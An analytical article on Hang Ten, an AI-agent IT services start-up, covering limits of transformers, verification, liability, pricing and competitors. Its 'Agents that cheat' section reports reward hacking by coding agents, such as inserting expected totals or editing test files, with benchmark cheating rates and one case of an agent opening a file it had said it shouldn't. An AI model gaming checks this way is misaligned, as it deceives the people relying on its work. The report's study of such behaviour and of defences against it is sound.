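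William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already studied this question in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They proved that an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided it may write a polynomial number of intermediate steps. "Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n³, so such a transformer can solve the cubic tasks in Theorem 1. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The paper also partly supports the Sikkas, because under standard assumptions a transformer that has to answer immediately can't solve even some quite simple problems.

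Theorem 1 has a problem even for a single pass, because the bound it relies on can be larger than the number of operations a task needs. Take n = 1,000, a prompt of N = 2,000 tokens and d = 4,096. A cubic task then needs about 10⁹ operations, while the bound, N²·d, is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, or 16 times as many. With a prompt twice as long as n, the task exceeds the bound only when n is more than 4d, which is 16,384 here. The gap is larger in the Sikkas' own example, matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but writing them out takes at least two million tokens, which makes N²·d more than ten million times as large. The model may still do the wrong arithmetic, but the proof depends on it being unable to do enough.

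The measured count doesn't fit the formula either. With N = 17 and this model's d of 3,072, N²·d is about 890,000, or roughly 25 million over all 28 of the model's layers. The measured figure is more than 4,000 times that. It does match another rule, twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 2 × 3.2 billion × 17, or about 1.09 × 10¹¹. For a short prompt, nearly all the work is multiplying by the model's stored weights. The Sikkas mention this computation and then leave it out, which is reasonable only for very long prompts.

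The time-hierarchy theorem proves only that some hard problems exist. Showing that a particular task is one of them requires a proof that no faster method could work, and such proofs are rare. The label O(n³) gives an upper limit on how long a known method takes, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. For example, the school method for multiplying matrices takes n³ steps, but Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and others have improved on it since.

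Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as hwayne and *Automation and Validation* (2025), a post on John D. Cook's website, both point out. The post concludes that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if somebody can identify the other 10%. To check a claimed product C of matrices A and B, for example, one can pick a random list of numbers r, compute A(Br) and Cr, and compare them. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, each round takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product by the standard method. A wrong product passes a round at most half the time, so 20 rounds leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error.

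The travelling-salesperson example is better, because confirming that a route is the shortest is hard. Confirming that a 20-city route is shorter than 900 kilometres only requires adding up 20 distances. Even the harder check doesn't require comparing every route. A method from the 1960s stores the best partial routes and reuses them, so it needs roughly n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds.

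A coding agent can also use the laptop by writing a short program for the route problem, having its harness run it and reading the result. Hang Ten's method depends on agents doing this. The Sikkas apply their limit to agents by assuming instead that all of an agent's operations take place inside the language model.

### The authors' answers

The Sikkas expected the objection about extra passes. They give two reasons for doubting that it helps reasoning models to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The first is that each step still does the same limited amount of computation, which isn't convincing, because every computer does large jobs in small steps. The second, that models can't write nearly enough steps for many complex tasks, is a real constraint.

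They cite work by researchers at Apple, who found that reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* explains that the model had to write out all 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. With 20 discs that is more than a million moves, so a model could fail because it ran out of room to write them, even if it understood the puzzle. A program of about ten lines can print all the moves.

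The Sikkas expect more of composite systems, writing that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They also mention efforts to combine models with more rigorous methods, including those of Vianai, which had a commercial interest. This concession covers most of what Hang Ten offers, since models, test programs and engineers work together to produce its software. Sikka's company is therefore less at odds with his paper than it seems. But in making the concession, the Sikkas also withdraw much of their claim about agents in Theorem 1.

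Amit Zavery of ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, used a similar defence. According to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, he said the paper's conclusions don't apply to his company's agents because they rely less on a language model. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is a fair reading of the paper.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a different argument, which the objections about passes and tools don't refute. It starts from undecidable problems, which no computer can solve in every case, however long it runs. One is whether a given program will ever stop. No agent can therefore check all software perfectly, but neither can any other program, and engineers routinely show that a particular payroll run will finish.

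The proof in *Hallucination Stations* therefore doesn't establish that agents can't check business software. Whether they check it well enough is a practical question.

### What tests, review and proof can establish

A test shows that the software gave the expected result for one input. If the software correctly processes 500 of Halden's real invoices, chosen at random, Halden can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 0.6% of such invoices wrong. (A rough rule is to divide three by the number of tests.) At 200,000 invoices a year, that allows up to 1,200 errors. To lower that limit to two a year, Halden would need 300,000 successful tests. Agents can run that many cheaply, but someone has to supply the correct result for each invoice.

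Consistency checks don't need those answers. *Automation and Validation* gives the example of checking that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, and calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. In accounting, debits must equal credits, but an invoice with the wrong tax code can still balance.

Tests also miss problems nobody thought to test for, such as a network failure halfway through a payment run. The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reports rising demand for tools that simulate such failures in AI-written applications.

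Human review can catch faults that no test covers, because a good reviewer may ask why the program does something at all. But it is slow. At 300 lines an hour, one careful reviewer would need about 17 months to read 800,000 lines, the size of GitHub's recent rewrite. A team of three can't read all its code that carefully and still do the work of thirty, so it has to choose what to read closely. Payments, tax and access rights would be sensible choices.

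Another agent can read all of the code. RTInsights' *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn’t. Should It?* objects that a language model checking another's output is, at best, like a pilot checking her own flight plan. Both models may have the same blind spots, which is a good reason to use a different model or a conventional program for some of the checks, though two human reviewers from the same firm can share blind spots too.

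A formal proof covers every possible input. An engineer or an agent writes the required property in mathematical language, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. Halden could have a proof that no sequence of entries ever leaves its ledger out of balance. The proof would show that the ledger starts in balance and that every type of entry keeps it there. It wouldn't have to check every state, which the Sikkas warn is impossible for a large system. They are right that the number of states grows quickly, since fifty yes-or-no settings have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Business software seldom comes with such proofs, mostly because few of its requirements are written precisely enough to prove.

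All three methods compare the software with a specification, so none of them helps much if the specification is wrong. Suppose Halden's distributor contracts promise a 4% rebate on sales after returns, but the specification leaves out "after returns". The tests pass because their expected answers come from the specification. The reviewer finds that the code matches it, and a proof shows that the code follows it for every possible order. Halden then pays rebates on returned pumps, and the distributors have no reason to complain. If 40 distributors each return €150,000 of pumps a year, Halden overpays by €240,000 annually.

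Someone who knows the contracts could catch this, or the team could compare the new rebates with what Halden paid last year. That is the best argument for leaving certification to the customer. The accountable person at Halden has to check the specification against the business, and should do so before the agent writes anything.

Best Practice AI's *Daily Brief* (2026) describes a June survey of 157 companies by the technology news site VentureBeat. Half of the companies had released an AI agent or feature that passed internal evaluations and then failed in front of a customer. Only 5% fully trusted their automated evaluations, and the most common complaint was that the results matched real-world outcomes poorly. The survey is only a rough guide to Hang Ten's work, because the companies chose to take part and it covers AI features rather than ordinary software written by AI.

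### Flaws in code that agents write

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Wessling that 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with human programmers.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examines 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others can review before accepting them. Five commercial agents wrote most of them, and humans wrote 4,027. Among those the study could analyse, 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of the human ones.

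Projects reversed 11.5% of human-written changes within 90 days of accepting them, compared with 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent from the start-up Cognition. The choice of agent seems to matter more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. But people may give agents easier jobs, and the patterns are only signs of possible flaws. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they reflect much older agents.

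In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, copy security flaws from the code around them, an important question for Hang Ten. In one experiment, they took five widely used C and C++ programs, removed code where a memory flaw had once been found, and asked the agent to write the missing part. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the program was safe.

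The share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when unsafe code was nearby. In a second experiment, the agents wrote 96 new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need for the task. When the existing applications had flaws, the share of correct and secure results was only 3.4 points lower than with no existing applications. The effect may be strongest when the old code closely resembles what the agent has to write. Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

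Moving old reports to a new SAP system is close to the worse case, since the old program is the obvious model for the new one. If a fifteen-year-old report shows every salary to anyone who opens it because its programmer left out the check on access rights, an agent may well leave it out too. A flaw in a reusable skill could spread to several customers in the same way. The agents also wrote safer applications when the neighbouring ones were safe, so it is worth some of the engineer's time to fix the old code first, or at least the parts that agents will imitate.

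Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, and on average the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This counts against the Sikkas' claim that agents can't check each other, and against the comparison with the pilot, because even agents reviewing their own code caught most of the flaws, though they missed about three in ten. The figure covers only flawed code, so it doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms on sound code.

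### Agents that cheat

An agent may also pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully because a model may otherwise learn to earn the reward in an unintended way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes how an agent on a programming task might write the expected answers into the program or edit the test files. An agent that couldn't get Halden's November report to match could insert November's total.

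The security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for many current models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it developed some of its new benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia.

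Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, ran a broader test at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. They gave agents difficult assignments in ten categories and left a way to cheat within reach, such as another candidate's answer. In the software engineering category, agents had to fix a fault in a program whose history contained the official fix, and looking for that fix counted as cheating. Three models appear in both sets of results:

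| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

The same one of the three is the most honest in both sets, but cheating rates depend heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of Gray Swan's best model, cheated 47% of the time on CheatBench overall but never in software engineering, where another agent cheated 68% of the time.

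At the rates Gray Swan found, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 16 reports in a migration of 2,000, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on more than 1,200. The actual numbers should be much lower, because both benchmarks tempt agents to cheat and an agent would gain nothing by cheating on most reports. But the difference between models is large enough that a customer should ask Hang Ten which ones it uses.

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not reliably. Phan and colleagues found that instructions such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially, but one made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. In another of their examples, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

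Hang Ten can take better precautions that don't depend on the agent's honesty, such as keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them and having a second model read the code for inserted answers. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and that extra hidden tests added little. A hidden test is still easy for Halden to run, because a report with November's total typed into it will be wrong in December.

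### Who pays when the software fails

If Halden's new system puts the wrong tax code on its export invoices, the tax office will demand the money from Halden, even if an agent wrote the program. Halden's directors also remain responsible for its accounts, and an auditor's opinion doesn't change that. Likewise, if Hang Ten's work for Fresenius Kabi includes systems that affect the quality of medicines, the company has to validate those systems and answer to the regulators for them.

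Whether Halden can recover its loss from Hang Ten depends mainly on their contract. A software supplier typically promises that the system will meet the agreed specification and that it will fix defects reported within a set period. It excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps its total liability, often at the fees the customer has paid. Hang Ten probably can't pass much of a claim on to the company that made the AI model, since model makers usually accept little responsibility for what customers do with the output.

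A liability cap tied to fees falls as software gets cheaper, but the possible damage doesn't, because that depends on Halden's exports. Suppose the tax mistake costs Halden $2.5 million. Under such a cap, an integrator that charged $8.64 million would be liable for all of it. If Hang Ten did the job for a tenth of the price, its liability would stop at $864,000, and Halden would bear the other $1.6 million or so.

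The two companies may also disagree about whose mistake it was. If the code departs from the specification, Hang Ten is normally at fault. If the code follows a specification that Halden approved, as with the missing words about returns, Halden will probably have to pay. But a forward-deployed engineer from Hang Ten may have written that specification, and Halden could argue that it paid for expert advice and the advice was wrong. A dated record of who proposed and approved each rule would help settle the dispute.

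The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It is meant to compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, so it wouldn't help Halden recover its back taxes.

Halden can ask for a higher liability cap for the most expensive mistakes, such as tax errors and data breaches. It should also ask to see Hang Ten's professional liability insurance, because a young company that has spent its funding can't pay a large claim, even if the contract allows one.

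## Prices, growth and rivals

Hang Ten's small teams make it a better business than an integrator only if it can keep part of the savings instead of passing them all on to customers. Mayfield's claim that the company's leverage "grows with every project" doesn't address this. Leverage can mean output or revenue per employee, and a supplier that cuts its prices can greatly increase output per employee without increasing revenue per employee.

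Suppose an integrator puts 30 people on a year-long project and charges $100,000 for each, so the buyer pays $3 million. Hang Ten does the same work in the same year with three people. At a tenth of the old price it brings in $300,000, or $100,000 per head, exactly what the integrator got. At half the old price it brings in $1.5 million, or $500,000 per head. The general rule is

revenue per head = old revenue per head × gain in labour × share of the old price charged.

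The table adds costs, using the earlier assumption that each Hang Ten employee costs $400,000 a year, including the bill for AI models. It leaves out salespeople, managers and employees waiting for work.

| Share of the old price | Buyer pays | Revenue per head | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3m | $1m | $1.8m profit |
| 70% | $2.1m | $700,000 | $900,000 profit |
| 50% | $1.5m | $500,000 | $300,000 profit |
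| 40% | $1.2m | $400,000 | none |
| 10% | $300,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 loss |

With staff this expensive, a tenfold gain in labour productivity can't cover a tenfold price cut. A team based largely in India, at $150,000 a head, would break even at 15% of the old price.

Indian integrators are harder to undercut than the example implies. Business Standard's *Infosys Q2 results* (2026) gives Infosys's revenue for July to September 2026 as ₹492 billion, roughly $5.2 billion, and its headcount as 332,542. That is about $62,000 of revenue per employee a year. Thirty people at that rate would cost the buyer $1.86 million, and Hang Ten would have to charge about 65% of that to cover its three people. The average is rough because it includes employees no customer is paying for, and because staff who work in a customer's European or American offices cost more.

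### Whether leverage grows with every project

Hang Ten's revenue per head can keep growing only if later projects need less labour than earlier ones and prices fall more slowly than labour does.

Later projects could plausibly take less labour. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. If Hang Ten's labour fell at the same rate on similar projects and the first took three person-years, the second would take 2.4, the fourth 1.9 and the eighth 1.5. At a steady price of $1.5 million, revenue per person-year would almost double by the eighth project. But the gains would shrink, with the second project raising leverage by 25% and the twenty-first by about 1.6%. Mayfield's sentence would still be true at that point, but it would no longer be much of a reason to invest.

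Prices are unlikely to stay steady for long. Clients of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, want the same work for 25% to 30% less, according to *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026). If Hang Ten had to cut its price by 30% between its first and third projects, its revenue per person-year would return to its starting level.

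Wright's aeroplanes were also much more alike than Hang Ten's projects will be. If the company grows from 25 people to 250, most of its staff will have worked on few of the earlier projects, so the skills library will have to make up for their missing experience.

Hang Ten could support the claim by publishing the hours it spent on its first and fifth migrations of the same kind. Revenue per employee would be a worse test, since it also rises when a company signs one high-paying customer or uses subcontractors it doesn't count as staff.

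### Who keeps the savings

| Contract | What the buyer pays for | Who gains if the work takes less labour | Who pays if it takes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | Hours | The buyer, at once | The buyer |
| Fixed price | An agreed system | The supplier, until the next negotiation | The supplier |
| Results-based | A measured effect | Depends on the formula | The supplier |

Under a time-and-materials contract, the bill for the 30-person project drops to $300,000 if the supplier needs only three people and charges its usual rate. Hang Ten could ask for five times the usual rate, bringing the bill to $1.5 million. But purchasing departments compare rates, and some will reject one that high even though the total is lower than it would be with 30 people.

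Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier that finds a cheaper way to do the work keeps the savings until the contract ends, but it also pays for its own mistakes. At half the old price, Hang Ten's $300,000 profit would cover only nine extra person-months. A customer operating in three countries could easily use those up if it can't decide which country's way of working is correct.

Under results-based contracts, which the industry usually calls "outcome-based", the buyer might pay for each invoice processed or give the supplier a share of the money it saves. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues describe two examples, citing people familiar with the terms. Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed in February to split any savings from AI. The German utility E.ON pays HCLTech nothing for the first year of a cloud management contract, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results. If Hang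 Ten put ten people on a contract like E.ON's, it would spend $4 million before the first payment.

Both sides also have to agree on a measure that the supplier can't easily manipulate. Das's *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals* describes a healthcare contract in which Tech Mahindra's targets include cutting support tickets by about 40%. A supplier can do that by fixing the software or by making tickets harder to submit.

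TCS told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that about 80% of the contracts in its finance, human resources and other business services segment now depend on results. Das reports that such contracts still bring in only a small part of the industry's revenue (6% to 7% at the mid-sized firm Coforge) and that Infosys has yet to see an increase. The figures probably differ because TCS's covers routine work, such as processing invoices, where results are easy to count. A new finance system has no obvious unit to count, so results-based pricing probably suits Hang Ten's SAP managed service better than its work building new systems.

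Saurabh Gupta, president of the research firm HfS, told Das that new deals often combine a subscription for the supplier's platform, a charge for people's time and the AI's tokens, and a fee for performance. This mix might suit Hang Ten, because the customer would carry some of the risk of AI models becoming more expensive.

Whichever contract the supplier signs, the buyer can demand a lower price when it ends, and contracts now end sooner. The Financial Express opinion column *A smaller team augmented by AI tooling can now credibly bid* describes contracts shrinking from five years to 12 or 18 months because nobody can predict what the work will cost later. A supplier on a fixed price then keeps its savings for about a year instead of five.

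Some integrators are already promising very large reductions. Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told analysts that rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices despite the rising cost of chips. If he meant that they expect to use 70% to 80% less labour, their prices could fall to 20% to 30% of today's, which is below Hang Ten's break-even point in the example. Joshi called some of this competition "irrational". He has an interest in saying so, because his company has refused to take the same risks, but Infosys has also walked away from contracts it considered uneconomic.

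For now, the discounts that Persistent's clients want are much smaller than the savings Hang Ten claims. If integrators cut their prices by 30%, Hang Ten could charge half the old price, undercut them and still bring in $500,000 per employee. That opportunity lasts until enough rivals can do the work with equally small teams, which may take only a few years because anyone can buy coding agents.

### Two forecasts for IT services

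In March 2026 analysts at the investment bank Jefferies warned that IT services could be among the first industries that AI seriously disrupts, according to ifeng. They said AI is gradually automating the development, testing, maintenance and operations work that IT services firms sell. Infosys was more optimistic in June, telling investors that the market for "AI-first" services would reach $300 billion to $400 billion by 2030.

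Both could be right, because Infosys was forecasting the size of one part of the market, and the rest could shrink by more than that part adds. Its range equals 16% to 21% of Gartner's estimate for the whole IT services market in 2026. If AI destroyed a quarter of today's revenue by 2030 and the new services reached $400 billion, the industry would still be slightly smaller than it is now. Infosys was also addressing investors about a market it hopes to lead, when its shares had fallen by more than a third.

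The main disagreement is over how much of the work agents can do. Infosys co-founder S. Gopalakrishnan estimates in The Indian Express' *Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan* that software development is about 15% to 20% of the total effort. He expects automating it to have little effect during the transition, and thinks new work, such as curating data and connecting AI to existing systems, will enlarge the industry. On his figures, a team of 30 would shrink to about 24 or 25 if agents did all the programming and nothing else. Jefferies assumes agents will also do much of the testing, maintenance and operations.

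Hang Ten needs Jefferies to be closer to right, because a team of three is impossible if 80% of the work stays the same. Reassuring forecasts for Infosys should therefore worry Hang Ten's investors, at least when those forecasts assume that AI can do little of a project.

### The latest results

So far, growth at the large Indian firms has slowed but not stopped. TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1% to 3% in the April to June quarter, according to Ishwarbharath B and colleagues.

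Infosys is profitable but has almost stopped growing. Its revenue for July to September was 10.7% higher than a year earlier in rupees, but only 1.5% higher excluding currency effects. Profit rose 6.2%, to ₹78 billion, and the operating margin was 21%. In October the company cut its growth forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5–3% to 1–2%, also excluding currency effects (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*).

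The same results allow a rough test of the two forecasts. Infosys says AI work made up 10.5% of its revenue, or about $540 million, and grew 29% from the quarter before, an increase of roughly $120 million. Total revenue rose by only 1.2%, or about $60 million, so revenue from everything else must have fallen by about $60 million, or 1.3%, in three months. On these figures, Infosys gained about twice as much revenue from AI work as it lost elsewhere. But Infosys decides what counts as AI work, and if it counted projects it would have won anyway, both the growth and the decline are smaller than they look.

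Infosys also added 4,480 employees in the quarter, an increase of 1.4%. Its headcount grew slightly faster than its revenue, the opposite of what Mayfield expects from Hang Ten. One quarter is too short to prove much, since a firm may hire before it starts a big project, and Infosys had just signed $5.2 billion of large contracts, including one worth more than $2 billion.

Brokers mostly expect the slow growth to last about two more years. Choice Institutional Equities forecasts growth of 2.9% for the largest Indian firms in the year to March 2027 and 3.85% the year after, according to Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* Nomura is more optimistic and calls the threat of obsolescence "overblown". It thinks the loss of revenue to AI could start to ease within two or three quarters, partly because TCS and Infosys have told investors that AI has already lowered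 prices across most of their business. That forecast therefore relies partly on the firms' own claims, and it assumes that agents won't improve enough to cause another round of price cuts.

Share prices have moved much more than revenue. On June 8 the Nifty IT index, which covers ten Indian IT companies, was at 28,712, down 24% for the year (Business Today, *TCS, HCL Tech, Infosys, Wipro among top IT losers*, 2026). At the start of July the sector was heading for its worst performance in 18 years (Business Today, *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years*, 2026). By the morning of December 1 the index had recovered to about 32,968, which was 15% above the June figure but still about 13% below where it began the year (Business Standard, *Nifty IT falls 2% as rupee, AI rally weigh on sentiment*).

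TCS shares reached ₹2,501.90 on November 23 after rising more than 5% in a morning, according to NDTV Profit's *TCS, Tech Mahindra Surge Up To 5%* (2026). An analyst in Mint's *TCS vs Infosys vs Wipro shares* (2026) gave ₹1,060 and ₹1,145 as the levels to watch for Infosys, which was presumably trading between them.

The recovery is weak evidence that the services business has improved. Investors were selling chipmakers and other AI shares and wanted companies that hadn't spent heavily on data centres. Indian IT shares were cheap, at about 14 to 17 times the past year's earnings. One of Mint's analysts argued that customers will need engineers if AI disappoints and integrators if it succeeds. The argument is fair but omits how many of them customers will need and at what price.

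### Projects that customers had shelved

Sikka says more than half of Hang Ten's current opportunities are projects that customers had shelved. If that is typical, cheaper software would create new work, and Hang Ten could grow without taking much business from Infosys.

More projects don't necessarily mean more revenue, though. Suppose Halden Pumps has shelved five ideas that would be worth $2 million, $900,000, $600,000, $250,000 and $80,000 to it, and a supplier would charge the same price to build each.

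| Price of each project | Number worth building | Halden's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| $500,000 | 3 | $1.5 million |
| $100,000 | 4 | $400,000 |

Halving the price raises Halden's spending by half, because two more projects become worthwhile. Cutting it to a tenth gives Halden four useful systems, but its suppliers earn much less than they did at the start. Customers as a whole would have to buy ten times as many projects at that price to keep revenue level. Nobody knows how long their lists of shelved projects are, or how quickly the projects' value falls further down the lists.

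Sikka's figure can't settle this because it counts opportunities, not contracts. Customers may be happy to discuss an old idea with a famous founder but less willing to pay for it. Hang Ten may also attract an unusual number of shelved projects because it is new. A finance director who wouldn't trust a four-month-old company with the main ledger might let it try a project that nobody was otherwise going to build.

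Companies also shelve projects for reasons other than price. If Halden dropped a plan for a shared price list because its three country managers couldn't agree on the prices, cheap code won't get the project restarted. Hang Ten could make the comparison more useful by recording why each customer shelved its project and how many of those projects Hang Ten finished.

Other evidence gives some support to Sikka's view. The GitHub and Bun rewrites were projects their owners would not have attempted without AI. K. Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, says new work has so far made up for the revenue lost to AI, and Persistent's chief executive says AI helps it win larger deals than before. However, integrators also report that customers are using AI to do some work themselves. If software gets cheaper, companies could want much more of it but pay outsiders to build less.

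### The rivals

The big integrators have responded by allying with the companies that make the models. Accenture and Google Cloud plan to have 1,000 forward-deployed engineers, at least 40 times the number of people Hang Ten employed in September. Infosys works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. TCS is also adding embedded engineers and looking for AI companies to buy.

Infosys's AI revenue in one quarter was more than six times everything Hang Ten has raised. Much of that revenue probably comes from existing customers, whom Hang Ten will find hard to reach. Infosys can also include AI work in a larger contract and accept a thin profit on it.

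The mid-sized Indian firms may be more dangerous rivals. From April to June, Persistent's revenue grew 16% and Coforge's grew by about a third, partly through acquisitions. Phil Fersht, the chief executive of HFS Research, told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that smaller firms win pilot projects by sending senior people quickly and being flexible about price. Hang Ten offers much the same thing, but Persistent and Coforge can do so while paying Indian salaries, and they have thousands of employees and years of finished projects that a new customer can ask about.

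Publicis Sapient, the technology consulting arm of the advertising group Publicis, uses methods closer to Hang Ten's. Its chief executive, Nigel Vaz, says in *On AI, we were always Navy SEALs, never regular army* (Abrar, 2026) that the company has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in its own products. One of them, Slingshot, reads old COBOL programs and writes specifications that explain what the original programmers intended. Another, Sustain, uses AI to lead the work of keeping a customer's systems running, much as Hang Ten proposes to do for SAP. Vaz also says his company cut a bank's 70-step process for accepting new customers to a few steps, with a person checking the result.

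Vaz is promoting his own company, and the bank is unnamed. But Publicis Sapient advises Carrefour, Goldman Sachs and Unilever, and much like Hang Ten, it combines small expert teams with an in-house AI platform, so Hang Ten can't expect customers to find the idea unusual.

Among the start-ups, 8090 Labs is the best-known rival, mainly because its founder is the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. It sells Software Factory, a platform that uses AI agents to help a team turn a list of requirements into working code. A company with good engineers might prefer to buy such a tool and do the work itself, while Hang Ten suits a company that wants someone else to be responsible for the result. RapidCanvas is more similar to Hang Ten because it also sends engineers along with its platform, and it has more finished work to show.

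AI laboratories have also set up services arms, with engineers who help large customers use the laboratories' own models. These engineers know the models better than anyone else and may get to try new ones first. A laboratory can also afford to lose money on the engineers if the customer then spends heavily on tokens for years, while Hang Ten has to make its profit on the project.

Nomura believes the laboratories will have to sell through service providers, because the providers understand how large companies work. That gives integrators some protection, but it probably won't last in every field. Laboratories can hire people who know finance systems, as Hang Ten did.

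### The case for independence

Sikka argues that large companies need a supplier independent of any platform, and he has refused offers to buy Hang Ten. This is a good argument against the laboratories' services arms. Nomura also points to their conflict of interest, since a laboratory earns more when customers use more tokens, while a services firm is supposed to lower customers' costs. An engineer from a laboratory is unlikely to tell Halden that a competitor's model is more honest and half the price, or that a forty-line program would do the job without a model.

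An independent supplier also has conflicts of interest. One that bills by the hour gains from slow work, and one that owns a framework like Hobie will tend to recommend it. A fixed price that includes the AI bill gives Hang Ten a better reason to avoid wasting tokens than its independence does.

The argument is weaker against the integrators. Infosys works with two competing laboratories, so it can recommend either. Hang Ten also has close ties to SAP through its leaders and its migration work, although SAP has no reported stake in it. A customer that asks Hang Ten whether to keep SAP will get an informed opinion, but from people who know SAP's products much better than the alternatives.

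Hang Ten also depends on other companies' models, even though it is independently owned. In the example above, suppose $150,000 of the three-person team's $1.2 million cost goes on AI models. If the model maker doubles its prices after Hang Ten has agreed to do the job for $1.5 million, Hang Ten's profit falls from $300,000 to $150,000. It can switch to another model, but it would have to repeat much of its testing. Few companies sell the strongest models, and some of them now compete with Hang Ten for customers.

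A big integrator depends on those companies too, but it has more bargaining power because it can promise a laboratory thousands of users in exchange for a discount and early access. It can also cover the cost of a failed project, which should matter to a customer replacing its payroll system in 30 countries. In a single quarter, Infosys produced $928 million in free cash flow (the cash left after running and investing in the business), nearly eleven times Hang Ten's total funding.

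Size also has disadvantages. According to the Financial Express column, a large workforce is turning into overhead as customers start to pay for results, though the big firms have long customer relationships and knowledge of particular industries. Infosys also has over 300,000 people to keep busy, while Hang Ten has no such workforce to protect when it recommends a method that saves labour. That seems a stronger reason to choose Hang Ten than its independence from platforms, and it applies even if every customer ends up using the same model.

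The refused offers are hard to interpret without knowing the bidders and the amounts. It would not be surprising if buyers were interested, since TCS says it wants AI acquisitions and experienced enterprise engineers are scarce. Sikka may have refused because he expects Hang Ten to be worth far more, or because the bids were low. His investors would have had little reason to urge him to accept a bid near the price they had just paid, since they would have roughly got their money back.

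Hang Ten's independence may not last, which matters to customers that choose it for that reason. Venture funds typically run for about ten years and have to return money to their own investors, usually by selling their shares to a larger company or on the stock market. Sikka can refuse offers in 2026, but Mayfield and Xora will eventually need to sell their shares, and Halden may still be using the software when they do.
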